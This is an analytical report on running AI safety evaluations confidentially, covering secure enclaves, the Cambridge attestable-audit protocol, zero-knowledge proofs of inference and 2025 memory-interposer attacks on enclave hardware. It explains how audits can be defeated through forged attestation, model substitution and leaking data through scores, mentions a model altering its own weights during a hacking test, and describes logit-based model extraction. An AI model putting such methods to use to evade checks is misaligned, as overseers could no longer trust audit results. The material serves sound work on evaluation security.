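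The paper on the test does not report how Gemini performed. Neither do Google's or OpenMined's announcements, although Google's refers readers to the paper for its "findings". The paper also omits the number of prompts, the share of answers that AVERI judged unsafe and the time the test took. It gives the version of AILuminate as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.

These documents report nothing about Gemini's safety. This is understandable in a demonstration of technology, because the partners wanted to find out whether two organisations would put real secrets into the same enclave, and both organisations did. But people who rely on an assurance scheme need results about the model's safety.

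Scores would also have helped to show whether the secrecy was worthwhile. If Gemini did clearly worse on the reserve prompts than on the public practice prompts, that would suggest it had benefited from seeing the practice prompts or similar material in training. The ARC Prize Foundation makes a similar comparison between its public and semi-private puzzles. AVERI could perhaps have done the same in the enclave with little extra work.

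The omission also shows that an enclave does not control what happens to a result after it leaves the enclave. The technology kept Google from reading the questions, but AVERI's freedom to publish a bad score would depend on its agreement with Google. A reader cannot tell from the paper whether Google had a right to approve the results, whether AVERI chose to withhold them, or whether the partners had never planned to release any. A developer could use an enclave for the test and still demand the kind of veto that OpenAI has over findings about its unreleased models.

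### Larger models and other kinds of test

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one graphics chip, but the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of enclaves. Spreading a model over many machines creates new ways to leak information. After the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about a proprietary model, and that researchers would have to study this.

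Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The slowdown cited in the paper is less than 5%, a figure that comes from NVIDIA's engineers in 2023, not from the Gemini test. Even if the slowdown were several times higher for a large cluster, a developer could easily tolerate it for an occasional evaluation.

Tests of AI agents may be harder to run inside an enclave. An agent carries out a task in many steps, often by browsing the web, running programs or using other companies' services. An enclave that blocks outgoing messages would prevent much of this. The evaluator would have to build a copy of whatever the agent needed inside the enclave, which would work better for a test on a simulated computer network than for one that uses the live internet.

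Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves might make tests of advanced hacking ability safer. If a model tried to alter its own weights or the software around it, they write, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. This does not fit well with their warning that an administrator might log in and change a program after the chip had signed its report. A fingerprint taken when software loads does not automatically change when someone alters the software later, so the enclave would have to keep measuring itself throughout the test, using a monitor that the model could not tamper with.

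Enclaves could be more immediately useful for white-box tests, since developers seldom hand over their weights. In an enclave, the evaluator's code could analyse the model's internals and release only the findings. The Gemini test involved only prompts and answers, so it did not show how well this would work. A developer would also have to check that the findings did not reveal too much about the weights.

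### Legal agreements and code review

Trask and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is now "the procedural overhead and human coordination required for legal agreements and code review", rather than the hardware. They do not report how many hours this work took in 2026. OpenMined thanked Google's legal, security and engineering staff in its announcement, which gives some idea of who had to be involved.

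The test's security also relied on contracts from the start. The people who wrote the AILuminate prompts worked for data providers under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within the working groups that had set the grading criteria. An enclave cannot stop writers from disclosing prompts they already know, so if one of them had sold the prompts to Google, every check on the chip and its software would still have succeeded.

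The enclave replaced only Google's promise not to keep or read the questions while its model answered them. Agreements covered the writing of the questions before the test. AVERI's handling of the answers afterwards depended on its own discretion and any agreement it had made.

Repeated audits may require less legal work. In both trials, participants compared what they wanted to the padlock that web browsers have used to mark a secure connection. The browser automatically checks a chain of certificates before showing the padlock. An evaluator might similarly see a single sign that an enclave was running approved software.

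The comparison has limits. A browser's padlock shows that a connection is encrypted and reaches the right website, but not what the website will do with the data. For an enclave, someone still has to decide which software to approve and review it again whenever it changes. A developer that updates its code every week would create a lot of work for reviewers, though they could save time by checking only the changes.

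In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential for commercial, privacy or national security reasons. They plan to use PySyft, and NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards and best practices. NIST's example of something to measure is AI's effect on workers' productivity, so the project is not only about dangerous capabilities.

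NIST and OpenMined do not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. Other government work on evaluation has moved faster. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a NIST programme that will grade models on exclusive data, which NIST will presumably have to keep from the developers it tests. In October, the data company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISSI, which appears to be the same centre under a new name (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

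A voluntary standard could settle several questions that the Gemini test left to private negotiation. It could require that someone other than the developer verify the attestation, and that evaluators disclose any code they could not inspect. It could also include standard contract terms on who may read the answers, who may publish the scores and how to resolve grading disputes. Each new pair of organisations would then have less to negotiate, though they would still have to sign an agreement.

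## Attestable Audits and zero-knowledge proofs: results outsiders can check

The public cannot check which weights Google loaded for the Gemini test, or whether its customers use the same ones. An NDA would not change that, because it only limits what the two parties may reveal. Researchers have proposed giving outsiders evidence of what happened through signed records from secure enclaves or through zero-knowledge proofs.

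### The Cambridge protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol from the University of Cambridge that lets users check that the model answering them is one that received a particular audit score. The auditor first agrees on the audit code and test questions with a regulator. The developer does not see either. The protocol then has three steps:

1. Preparing the model. This step is for models that are too large for the enclave. The developer checks the enclave's attestation, encrypts the model and uploads it. The enclave makes a smaller copy by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. It then publishes a signed record containing fingerprints of both versions, as evidence that the copy came from the original.
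2. Running the audit. The developer uploads the encrypted model to a new enclave, and the auditor uploads the encrypted code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops faulty or malicious code from interfering with the rest of the system. It publishes a single overall result, with a signed record that ties the result to that model, code and set of questions.
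3. Serving users. The developer loads the model into another enclave, which compares its fingerprint with the published records and shuts down if they don't match. A user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back an answer, along with a signed record linking the prompt, the answer, the model and its audit score.

The records from the first two steps go into a transparency log, a public list that anyone can consult.

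The third step fills the gap left by the Gemini test. A user who received a dangerous answer could also take the signed record to a regulator to show that the audit had missed something. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator has to show in court after an accident that the model driving the car had passed its audit. The fingerprint check would also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

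Because the enclave publishes the score itself, neither party can suppress a bad result by staying silent. This partly replaces a contract clause guaranteeing publication. The machine's operator could still disconnect it before the score is published, and the protocol does not defend against that. But the auditor would know that the test had started and could report that no score had appeared.

### What the prototype cost

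The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which did not support graphics chips (GPUs). They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and quantized it to 4 bits per weight to fit it in memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which tested knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on an ordinary processor and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

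| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

In Schnabl and colleagues' table, the prototype's enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor. They put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the GPU ($2.61 to $0.12).

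Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary processor, but it cost twice as much per hour because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use. That estimate is much more cautious than the slowdown of less than 5% cited for the Gemini test.

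A small audit costs little. The model's summaries were typically 38 tokens long, so by a rough calculation 500 of them would take the enclave about three hours and cost little more than a dollar. Cost matters much more in the third step, where an enclave has to produce every answer the company's customers receive.

The enclave scored lower on the knowledge test partly because the 4-bit model often failed to follow the instruction to answer with a single letter. Of the answers the software could read, 57.4% were correct.

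### The audited copy and the model in use

The first step lets a developer have the small copy audited and then serve customers the full model. The signed record shows that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike.

The 4-bit and 8-bit versions behaved similarly in the researchers' comparison. The 4-bit version answered 56.2% of the knowledge questions correctly and the 8-bit version 57.5%, again counting only readable answers. The 4-bit version gave 12 toxic answers out of 500 and the 8-bit version 11. But these are averages on ordinary benchmarks, and a safety auditor may be looking for something that happens once in 10,000 answers. A dishonest developer who knew the quantization method might also be able to train a model that behaved well only after quantization. Auditing the full model in a larger enclave would avoid the problem, as would serving customers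 the quantized copy.

The prototype also requires everyone to trust Amazon, which designs the enclaves and runs the cloud that hosts them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so readers can choose which record to believe. This would make the result more credible but increase the risk of a leak, since a flaw in any one enclave could expose both the weights and the questions.

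### How a zero-knowledge audit works

A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on a chip manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses one to show that a model with secret weights achieved its published score.

The developer publishes a commitment, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the developer cannot later find different weights with the same fingerprint.

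The developer translates the model into a circuit, a long list of equations that all hold only if every step of the model's calculation was correct. It then runs the model on the test and generates a proof for each answer.

Anyone can check the proofs with a small public key, without having the weights or running the model. If a user later doubts an answer, the developer can prove that the model with the published fingerprint produced it.

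Proofs take much longer to generate than answers, so South and colleagues suggest that a company answer users immediately and prove the answers later. It could also prove only the answers that someone challenges. If users chose their challenges at random, a company that often substituted a cheaper model would probably get caught, with a small fraction of the computation needed to prove every answer.

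*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to training. In its system, ZKAudit, the developer publishes a fingerprint of every training example, then proves each update to the weights, starting from random weights or a public model. Outsiders can then propose an audit function, meaning any calculation on the data and weights, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct. For example, a photographer could ask whether any training image closely resembled one of theirs, which testing the finished model would not reliably reveal.

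ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture but not its weights. It also does not protect against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. The proof would show only that the developer trained correctly on whatever data it committed to.

### Why the developer still sees the test

Whoever generates a proof needs all the inputs to the calculation in readable form, which in an audit means the weights and the questions. The developer will not hand over the weights, so the auditor has to hand over the questions. This is why Bucknall and colleagues found that neither scheme kept the audit private from the developer.

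South and colleagues discuss private benchmarks. A developer could hide the questions from the public and publish only their fingerprint, which would let readers confirm that successive models had taken the same test. This would keep the questions off the internet, but the developer would still have them, and it has the most to gain from training on them.

If the developer has to publish the fingerprint of its weights before it sees the questions, it can't adapt the model to those questions. It could still train its next model on them, so the auditor would need new questions for each audit. Generating the proof inside an enclave would keep the questions secret, but then everyone would have to trust the chip manufacturer again.

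### How much faster the proofs have become

In 2024 zero-knowledge proofs were far too slow for commercial language models. South and colleagues tested a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters. Each proof covered one token and took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes), so a single machine would have needed about a month to prove 1,000 one-token answers. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

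ZKAudit was cheap only because the models were small and simple. Checking whether a film recommender had unfairly buried a film cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision required. A copyright check on 1,020 flower photographs cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, examined how recommendations would change if the training had been different, which required proving the training twice. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that $8,456 is 0.07% of the average cost of auditing the accounts of a large US company. That comparison makes ZKAudit look cheaper than it should, since a financial audit covers a whole company and theirs covered one small recommender.

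Proofs for language models have since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that *zkLLM*, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove an output of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The largest advances came in November 2026. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a given response. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters.

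| | South and colleagues, 2024 | Sable, 2026 | FlashProve, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 250,000 | 32 billion | 400 billion |
| Speed of proving | 1 token in 46 minutes | About 44 tokens per second | About 111 tokens per second |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| What one proof covers | One token | A whole reply | One token by default |

The two 2026 systems used powerful GPUs, so part of the improvement comes from hardware. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes proofs easier to generate than its size suggests. The improvement is still very large. As recently as April 2026, Bicakci called zero-knowledge proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*.

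Zero-knowledge proofs are now fast and cheap enough that an auditor could use them for an occasional test. FlashProve handles up to 1,024 tokens of text at a time and by default checks only the next token, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. By a rough calculation, 1,000 such answers would take under three hours on one GPU. Proving 1,000 long replies with Sable would cost about $64 and take a little over a day.

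Proving every answer given to customers would be much harder. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment takes to process the same text. Anthropic calls the system "intermediate progress", according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights. According to Solberg, about 20,000 proofs would be enough to expose a secret model, which is only 20 tests of 1,000 questions each. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for open models. Outsiders could in principle rerun a test on an open model themselves, so the proof mainly saves them the expense of doing so.

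Proofs of training have also improved, but they still cover very little of a real training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model on a 512-token sample, whereas companies train language models on trillions of tokens.

### Proving a slightly different model

Sable and FlashProve have a problem similar to the one with the Cambridge protocol's quantized copy. Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, where rounding varies slightly with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so both systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic.

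Converting the model changes some of its predictions. Solberg found that Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model and the original had the same most likely next token 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Many of these differences may be harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms. But an early difference can change the rest of a long answer, so an audit of the converted model is strong evidence about the product only if customers get the converted model too.

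Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid the conversion by proving a random sample of the ordinary model's calculations and allowing for rounding errors. But at the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Stricter settings require more computation. The method is at an early stage, and one full proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

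Song also points out a subtle leak. If the ordinary model and its converted version sometimes disagree, an honest company will sometimes be unable to prove an answer it gave. These failures depend on the model's hidden internal values, so someone who sent enough prompts and recorded the failures could learn something about those values.

A company could also cheat without changing the weights. Song's examples include changing the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt, reducing the reasoning before an answer, and dropping earlier parts of a conversation. A fingerprint of the weights would not reveal any of these changes, so the proof or the enclave's record would also have to cover the settings.

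### Computing on encrypted data

Two other cryptographic methods could in principle keep both sides' secrets without a trusted chip. In secure multi-party computation, the participants split their data into pieces that are meaningless alone, then compute a result together by exchanging messages. With fully homomorphic encryption, one party can calculate on data that another has encrypted, and only the owner of the key can read the result. An auditor could encrypt its questions, and the developer could run its model on them without being able to read them.

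Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation are still too slow for large models. Bicakci describes homomorphic encryption as impractical for them "by several orders of magnitude", and expects multi-party computation to scale poorly because of the communication it needs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) also identifies communication as a large part of the overhead. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that training even a small image model by multi-party computation, with protection against cheating, could require 5 petabytes of traffic and cost $450,000 in network fees.

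Encrypted computation is more realistic for smaller tasks. Bicakci suggests running the language model in an enclave and using encrypted computation for sensitive steps such as adding up scores. For example, several auditors could use multi-party computation to publish a combined failure rate without showing one another their individual results.

Neither method automatically proves to the public which model the developer used. The developer could run a cheaper model on the encrypted questions, and the auditor would see only the decrypted answers.

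### What outsiders can and cannot check

The table compares what each method offers. The entries for enclaves assume that the hardware works as intended.

| | Does the auditor get the weights? | Can the developer read the questions? | Can outsiders check which model was tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | Only if the developer shares them | Yes, if they pass through its servers | No |
| Enclave with public records | No | No | Yes |
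| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypted computation | No | No | Not without a further proof |

No NDA provides what the last column describes, a way for outsiders to check the results. When METR reported that Anthropic's redactions were reasonable, readers had to take METR's word for it. An NDA can allow an auditor to publish and can require the developer to supply the right model, but readers of the report cannot confirm that the developer did.

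Outsiders can still confirm only a narrow set of claims. Bicakci considers a funding agency that uses an AI model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write to please the model. After a rejection, an appeal board could use the enclave's signed record to check that the agency had applied the declared rules to the unaltered application. The board could not tell from the record whether the rules were fair or whether the model had applied them sensibly.

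The same is true of a safety audit. A developer could publish a genuine score on a test that was too easy. If the questions are secret, outsiders see only their fingerprint and have to trust that the auditor, and in the Cambridge protocol the regulator, chose good ones. But they no longer need to trust anyone's account of which model was tested or what it scored.

Enclaves and proofs suit different audits. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for audits on request when people want evidence they can recheck later without trusting any hardware, and enclaves when they are willing to trust it. For continuous checks on large volumes of activity, it recommends verifying only a sample of the calculations. An auditor with a secret test has another reason to prefer an enclave, because a zero-knowledge proof would normally reveal the questions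 to the developer.

### How much a score gives away

All these methods protect the inputs to a calculation, but the result can still reveal secrets. This is a concern in the Cambridge protocol because the developer cannot read the auditor's code, which could leak the model's weights.

One safeguard is to release very little. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each of which the model either passes or fails, and the enclave releases only the number of passes. That number can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000, so it carries at most

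log₂(1,001) ≈ 10 bits

of information. A list of which questions the model passed carries up to 1,000 bits. Full transcripts carry far more. If the model chooses each token from about 128,000 possibilities, a token can carry up to 17 bits, so 1,000 answers of 500 tokens can carry up to 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte.

The 4-bit model in the Cambridge prototype has roughly 32 billion bits of weights. Code that hid them in the score would need more than three billion runs to leak them all, but fewer than 4,000 if it could release transcripts it had written itself. These are worst cases, since genuine transcripts reveal much less about the weights than their size would allow. A developer should therefore insist that the enclave limit the size and format of the result. A score with 15 decimal places, for example, can hide more data than a whole number.

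Repeated tests weaken this protection. An auditor who learns the model's score on 1,000 questions, and then on the same questions with one removed, can tell whether the model passed that question. The developer could also work out the answer key by submitting fake models with preset answers and comparing their scores, though for 1,000 yes-or-no questions this would take at least 100 runs. Limiting the number of runs therefore protects both sides.

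The number of bits also does not measure how sensitive they are. A single bit could reveal that an unreleased model can help someone build a weapon, which the developer might consider its most important secret. An enclave cannot hide that from the auditor if the purpose of the test is to find it out.

Releasing less also makes an audit less informative. South and colleagues describe two ways to publish a zero-knowledge evaluation. The simpler one includes all the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy. The other adds a proof and reveals only the final score. But the answers could reveal problems that don't show up in the score. For example, a face-recognition system might have high overall accuracy but do much worse on women and people with darker skin. The parties could release a score for each group, which would still be only a few dozen bits, but they would have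 to think of the right groups beforehand.

### Extracting a model through its answers

Even an honestly run test can reveal technical details if the evaluator receives more than text. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) shows how to recover some of a model's design through a company's public interface.

Just before a language model chooses a token, it holds a list of h numbers, where h is known as the hidden dimension. Its last layer multiplies this list, x, by a large table of weights, W, to give a score for every token in its vocabulary:

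scores = W × x

There may be 100,000 scores, but they all depend on only h numbers, perhaps a few thousand. An attacker who collects more than h sets of scores can find h by using standard linear algebra to count how many sets are independent of one another. The attacker can also recover W from the same data, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover the last layer, but not the rest, of two older OpenAI models for less than $20.

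Auditors have good reasons to ask for next-token probabilities, which are closely related to these scores and make the same attack possible. An enclave would not prevent the attack if the parties had agreed to let it release these probabilities. In the Cambridge protocol, ordinary users could also try to extract the model through their prompts, which Schnabl and colleagues list as a remaining gap.

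Bucknall and colleagues suggest covering the risk by contract. This seems reasonable for a few known evaluators, who would gain only one layer by breaking the contract and would risk losing access to future models. It would work less well for a service with millions of users, even if all of them had accepted its terms.

Such a contract is harder to enforce when the test is secret. The attack requires systematic queries, which a developer might notice if it could read them, but in a double-blind test it cannot. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest software that detects the pattern automatically. The parties could run this software inside the enclave, where it would check the queries without revealing them to the developer. The parties would still need to agree on who investigates an alarm, since that person would have to read some of the secret questions.

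## The 2025 attacks on enclave hardware, and who controls the machine

In autumn 2025, two groups of university researchers showed that someone who can open a server can get around an enclave's memory encryption with cheap equipment. They called their attacks Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The attacks matter for audits because the owner of the building that houses the enclave may be a party to the audit.

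### Three attacks on memory encryption

All three attacks use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. According to Intel (2025), WireTap passively reads the encrypted data passing through the interposer, while Battering RAM redirects memory addresses, which lets an attacker read and change protected memory. TEE.fail extends the WireTap approach to newer servers.

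The main weakness is that server processors use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. An observer cannot decrypt the text directly but can see when a value repeats. If only a few values are possible, the observer can work out which encrypted text stands for which value, and eventually recover a secret key.

Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers resisted such attacks because their encryption changed with every write (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attributes the later, weaker design to a wish to protect more memory, up to 1 terabyte instead of 512 megabytes.

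| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 (newer) |
| Access needed | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Direct physical access | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
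| What failed | Secrecy of memory and protection against changes to it | Secrecy of memory, then attestation | Attestation on Intel; secrecy of memory on AMD |

Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts and argue that a hobbyist could do the same. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that TEE.fail requires control of the operating system. This makes the attack harder for a burglar or a remote hacker, but it is little obstacle to the company that owns the server, which already controls the building and the software.

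An attacker who reads an enclave's memory gets the secrets on that machine, but one who steals its attestation key can do wider damage, because the key can sign a report for a different computer. Chuang and colleagues took such a key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date, then made unprotected workloads pass as genuine enclaves.

### NVIDIA's confidential GPUs

Large models run mainly on GPUs, so an audit needs protection there too. The memory of an NVIDIA H100, the GPU in the Gemini test, is in the same package as the chip, where an interposer made for memory slots cannot reach it. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues got around this without attacking the GPU by presenting a genuine attestation report from a GPU in another computer as their own.

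A confidential GPU depends on the CPU beside it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that sensitive code and data pass through a protected virtual machine on the CPU before they reach the GPU. That virtual machine also configures the GPU, so anyone who breaks into it can undermine the protection of both.

Gu and colleagues also looked for leaks between the two chips. NVIDIA's software encrypted the contents of commands to the GPU's control processor but left much of the accompanying information readable. An attacker might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands, and could estimate the size of some transfers from how long they took. The researchers did not report recovering anyone's data or model weights this way.

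The researchers could not fully check the route that carries datasets and model weights, because NVIDIA keeps the software for it closed, so they could only reason about how it should work. In an audit, that route would carry the evaluator's questions and the developer's model.

Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes an attack that used an RTX 3060 graphics card to take full control of its host computer. The RTX 3060 is a consumer card, not one of the data-centre GPUs that offer NVIDIA's confidential mode.

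### What the manufacturers can fix

Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement covering its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, leaves that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company has no plans for mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot fix current processors' memory encryption by updating their microcode, the low-level code inside the chip. A full repair would need new hardware, and Sakurai does not think waiting for it is realistic.

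The manufacturers' position is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers. Most of them trust the cloud company to guard its buildings, and want protection from hackers, other customers and remote administrators. But an evaluator whose questions are on the developer's own servers needs protection from the owner of the building, a protection the manufacturers have never promised.

Companies can patch many other flaws with software, though patches do not always last. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues at the University of Birmingham, says Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team. Battering RAM bypassed those fixes because they checked for false memory addresses when the server started, and the new device could introduce them later.

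A patch can reassure an evaluator only if the attestation report also correctly identifies the firmware version that is running. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that the reported version can be false on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. Each chip uses a root secret to derive a different signing key for each firmware version. The derivation runs only one way, so someone who breaks into old firmware should not be able to calculate the key for newer firmware. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret, which let them forge reports for any version.

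Their attack works without an interposer or anyone in the server room. It requires complete control of the host's software, including the motherboard firmware, but an operator can have that remotely. An evaluator should therefore not assume that locks and cameras are enough to protect this generation of chips.

AMD replied that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack first had to exploit a flaw the company had already disclosed. This answer is weak because AMD designed the versioned keys so that a break-in to old firmware would not compromise later versions, and Shen and Qin showed that this protection fails on Milan. Some of their proposed repairs would require hardware changes, so the simplest precaution for an evaluator is to refuse Milan machines.

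### What a forged report would do to an audit

Suppose a developer has stolen the attestation key from a server it owns. The developer tells the evaluator that an enclave is ready and sends a signed report. The evaluator checks the signature, certificates and software fingerprints, and all are correct. The evaluator then uploads the questions to an ordinary computer, where the developer can read them.

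The evaluator would get a plausible score and might never learn that anything was wrong. The forger could also change the score or test a different model. In a system like the Cambridge protocol, a forged record could enter the public log and mislead everyone who relied on it. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone reports the theft.

Evidence might still exist elsewhere, such as an interposer in a cupboard, camera footage or a message between employees. The KPMG and PwC leaks came to light through suspicious colleagues and documents, but here the developer would hold most of the documents. Forgery is also easier to repeat than a leak by a person, because a stolen key can sign many reports without anyone touching the server again.

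TEE.fail shows that the host of an Intel TDX enclave can break it alone, which undermines Trask and colleagues' argument that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip manufacturer. The Gemini test used TDX, and its host, Google, also owned the model, so the evaluators had to trust Google not to attack its own servers. There is no evidence that Google attacked them.

Google would have had little to gain from attacking its own servers to read test prompts in a pilot, and a lot to lose if its cloud customers found out. The incentive to attack would be stronger if a regulator used the score to decide whether a company could release its most valuable model.

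If the evaluator houses the machine instead, a dishonest evaluator could steal the model's weights, which are worth far more than most test sets. Developers therefore have good reason to refuse this arrangement. Even an evaluator whose staff everyone trusted would need very strong physical security to host the machine.

### Neutral hosts and physical custody

A neutral host has less reason to tamper with the server because it has no stake in the result. But the evaluator also needs to be able to tell that the test is running on the host's machine. Ordinary attestation identifies the software and shows that the chip is genuine, but not where the chip is. A developer could therefore claim to be using the host's data centre while running the test in its own.

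Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, addresses this using each processor's unique identification number. The organisation that houses the processor signs a certificate for that number. The evaluator then checks that the number in the certificate matches the one in the attestation report, which adds about 5 milliseconds. This check still catches an impostor who has stolen a key from another machine, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to its chip.

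Sakurai compares TEE Anchor with several alternatives:

| System | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD processors only; meant for cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages the machine | Evaluators must trust that organisation's physical security |
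| Proof of Cloud | Several independent organisations with a shared register | Expensive checks and a majority vote to add a machine |

Sakurai works for a confidential-computing company and naturally emphasises TEE Anchor's low cost. For a high-stakes audit, Proof of Cloud may be the better model, because its members can witness a machine in person and the expense matters less when an audit needs only a few servers. TEE Anchor explicitly does not cover attackers who have access to the organisation's own machines. If the developer is the host, TEE Anchor's certificate would confirm only that the server is on the developer's premises, where the developer could attack it.

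None of these systems shows whether anyone has opened the server since it was registered, so ruling that out requires physical custody of the machine. An evaluation may last only hours or days, so both parties could send someone to watch the machine, seal its case and inspect the memory slots before and after. This would be impractical for a service with millions of users but manageable for an occasional audit.

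Custody also has to start early enough, because someone who stole a key before the server arrived would not need to touch the server again. The parties could buy new hardware at random from ordinary stock, or reset the keys where the manufacturer allows it. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places, which would suit an assurance scheme that used the same few servers for all its audits.

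A shared set of servers would also be a tempting target, because it would eventually hold the secrets of every developer and evaluator in the scheme. Wiping the servers between audits would limit what a thief could take, but the host would need to be trustworthy for years instead of days.

### Why more enclaves can mean less secrecy

Repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggested, makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. A simple calculation shows how quickly the two effects diverge. Suppose that each of n enclaves has the same chance p of being compromised, independently of the others, and that people accept the result only if all the enclaves agree. Then:

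chance that a false result is accepted = pⁿ

chance that the secrets leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, using three enclaves instead of one lowers the chance of accepting a false result from 5% to about 0.01%, but raises the chance of a leak from 5% to about 14%.

The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the enclaves are unlikely to fail independently. Intel and AMD both use deterministic memory encryption, and TEE.fail worked against both. Two servers from different manufacturers may also contain the same NVIDIA GPU or be in the same data centre. A dishonest host could then attack both.

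The leak also matters in practice. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose operators run enclaves that all share one master key. They broke into a single enclave and obtained the key, which gave them access to the whole network's confidential data.

An evaluator could reduce the risk of exposing its questions by running the full test in one enclave and repeating only a small random sample in another. If the first enclave had falsified many answers, the sample would probably reveal it. The evaluator could also use public questions for the second run, though a cheat who recognised them could answer those honestly and falsify the rest. Neither approach helps the developer, whose weights still have to go to both machines, so evaluators and developers may disagree about how many enclaves to use.

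### Contracts with the host

Since the manufacturers exclude physical attacks, the parties need another protection against them. A contract with the host could forbid anyone from opening the server during the audit, require the host to keep camera footage and maintenance records, and let both parties inspect the machine afterwards. It could also set damages in advance, because an evaluator would struggle to prove how much a leaked question was worth.

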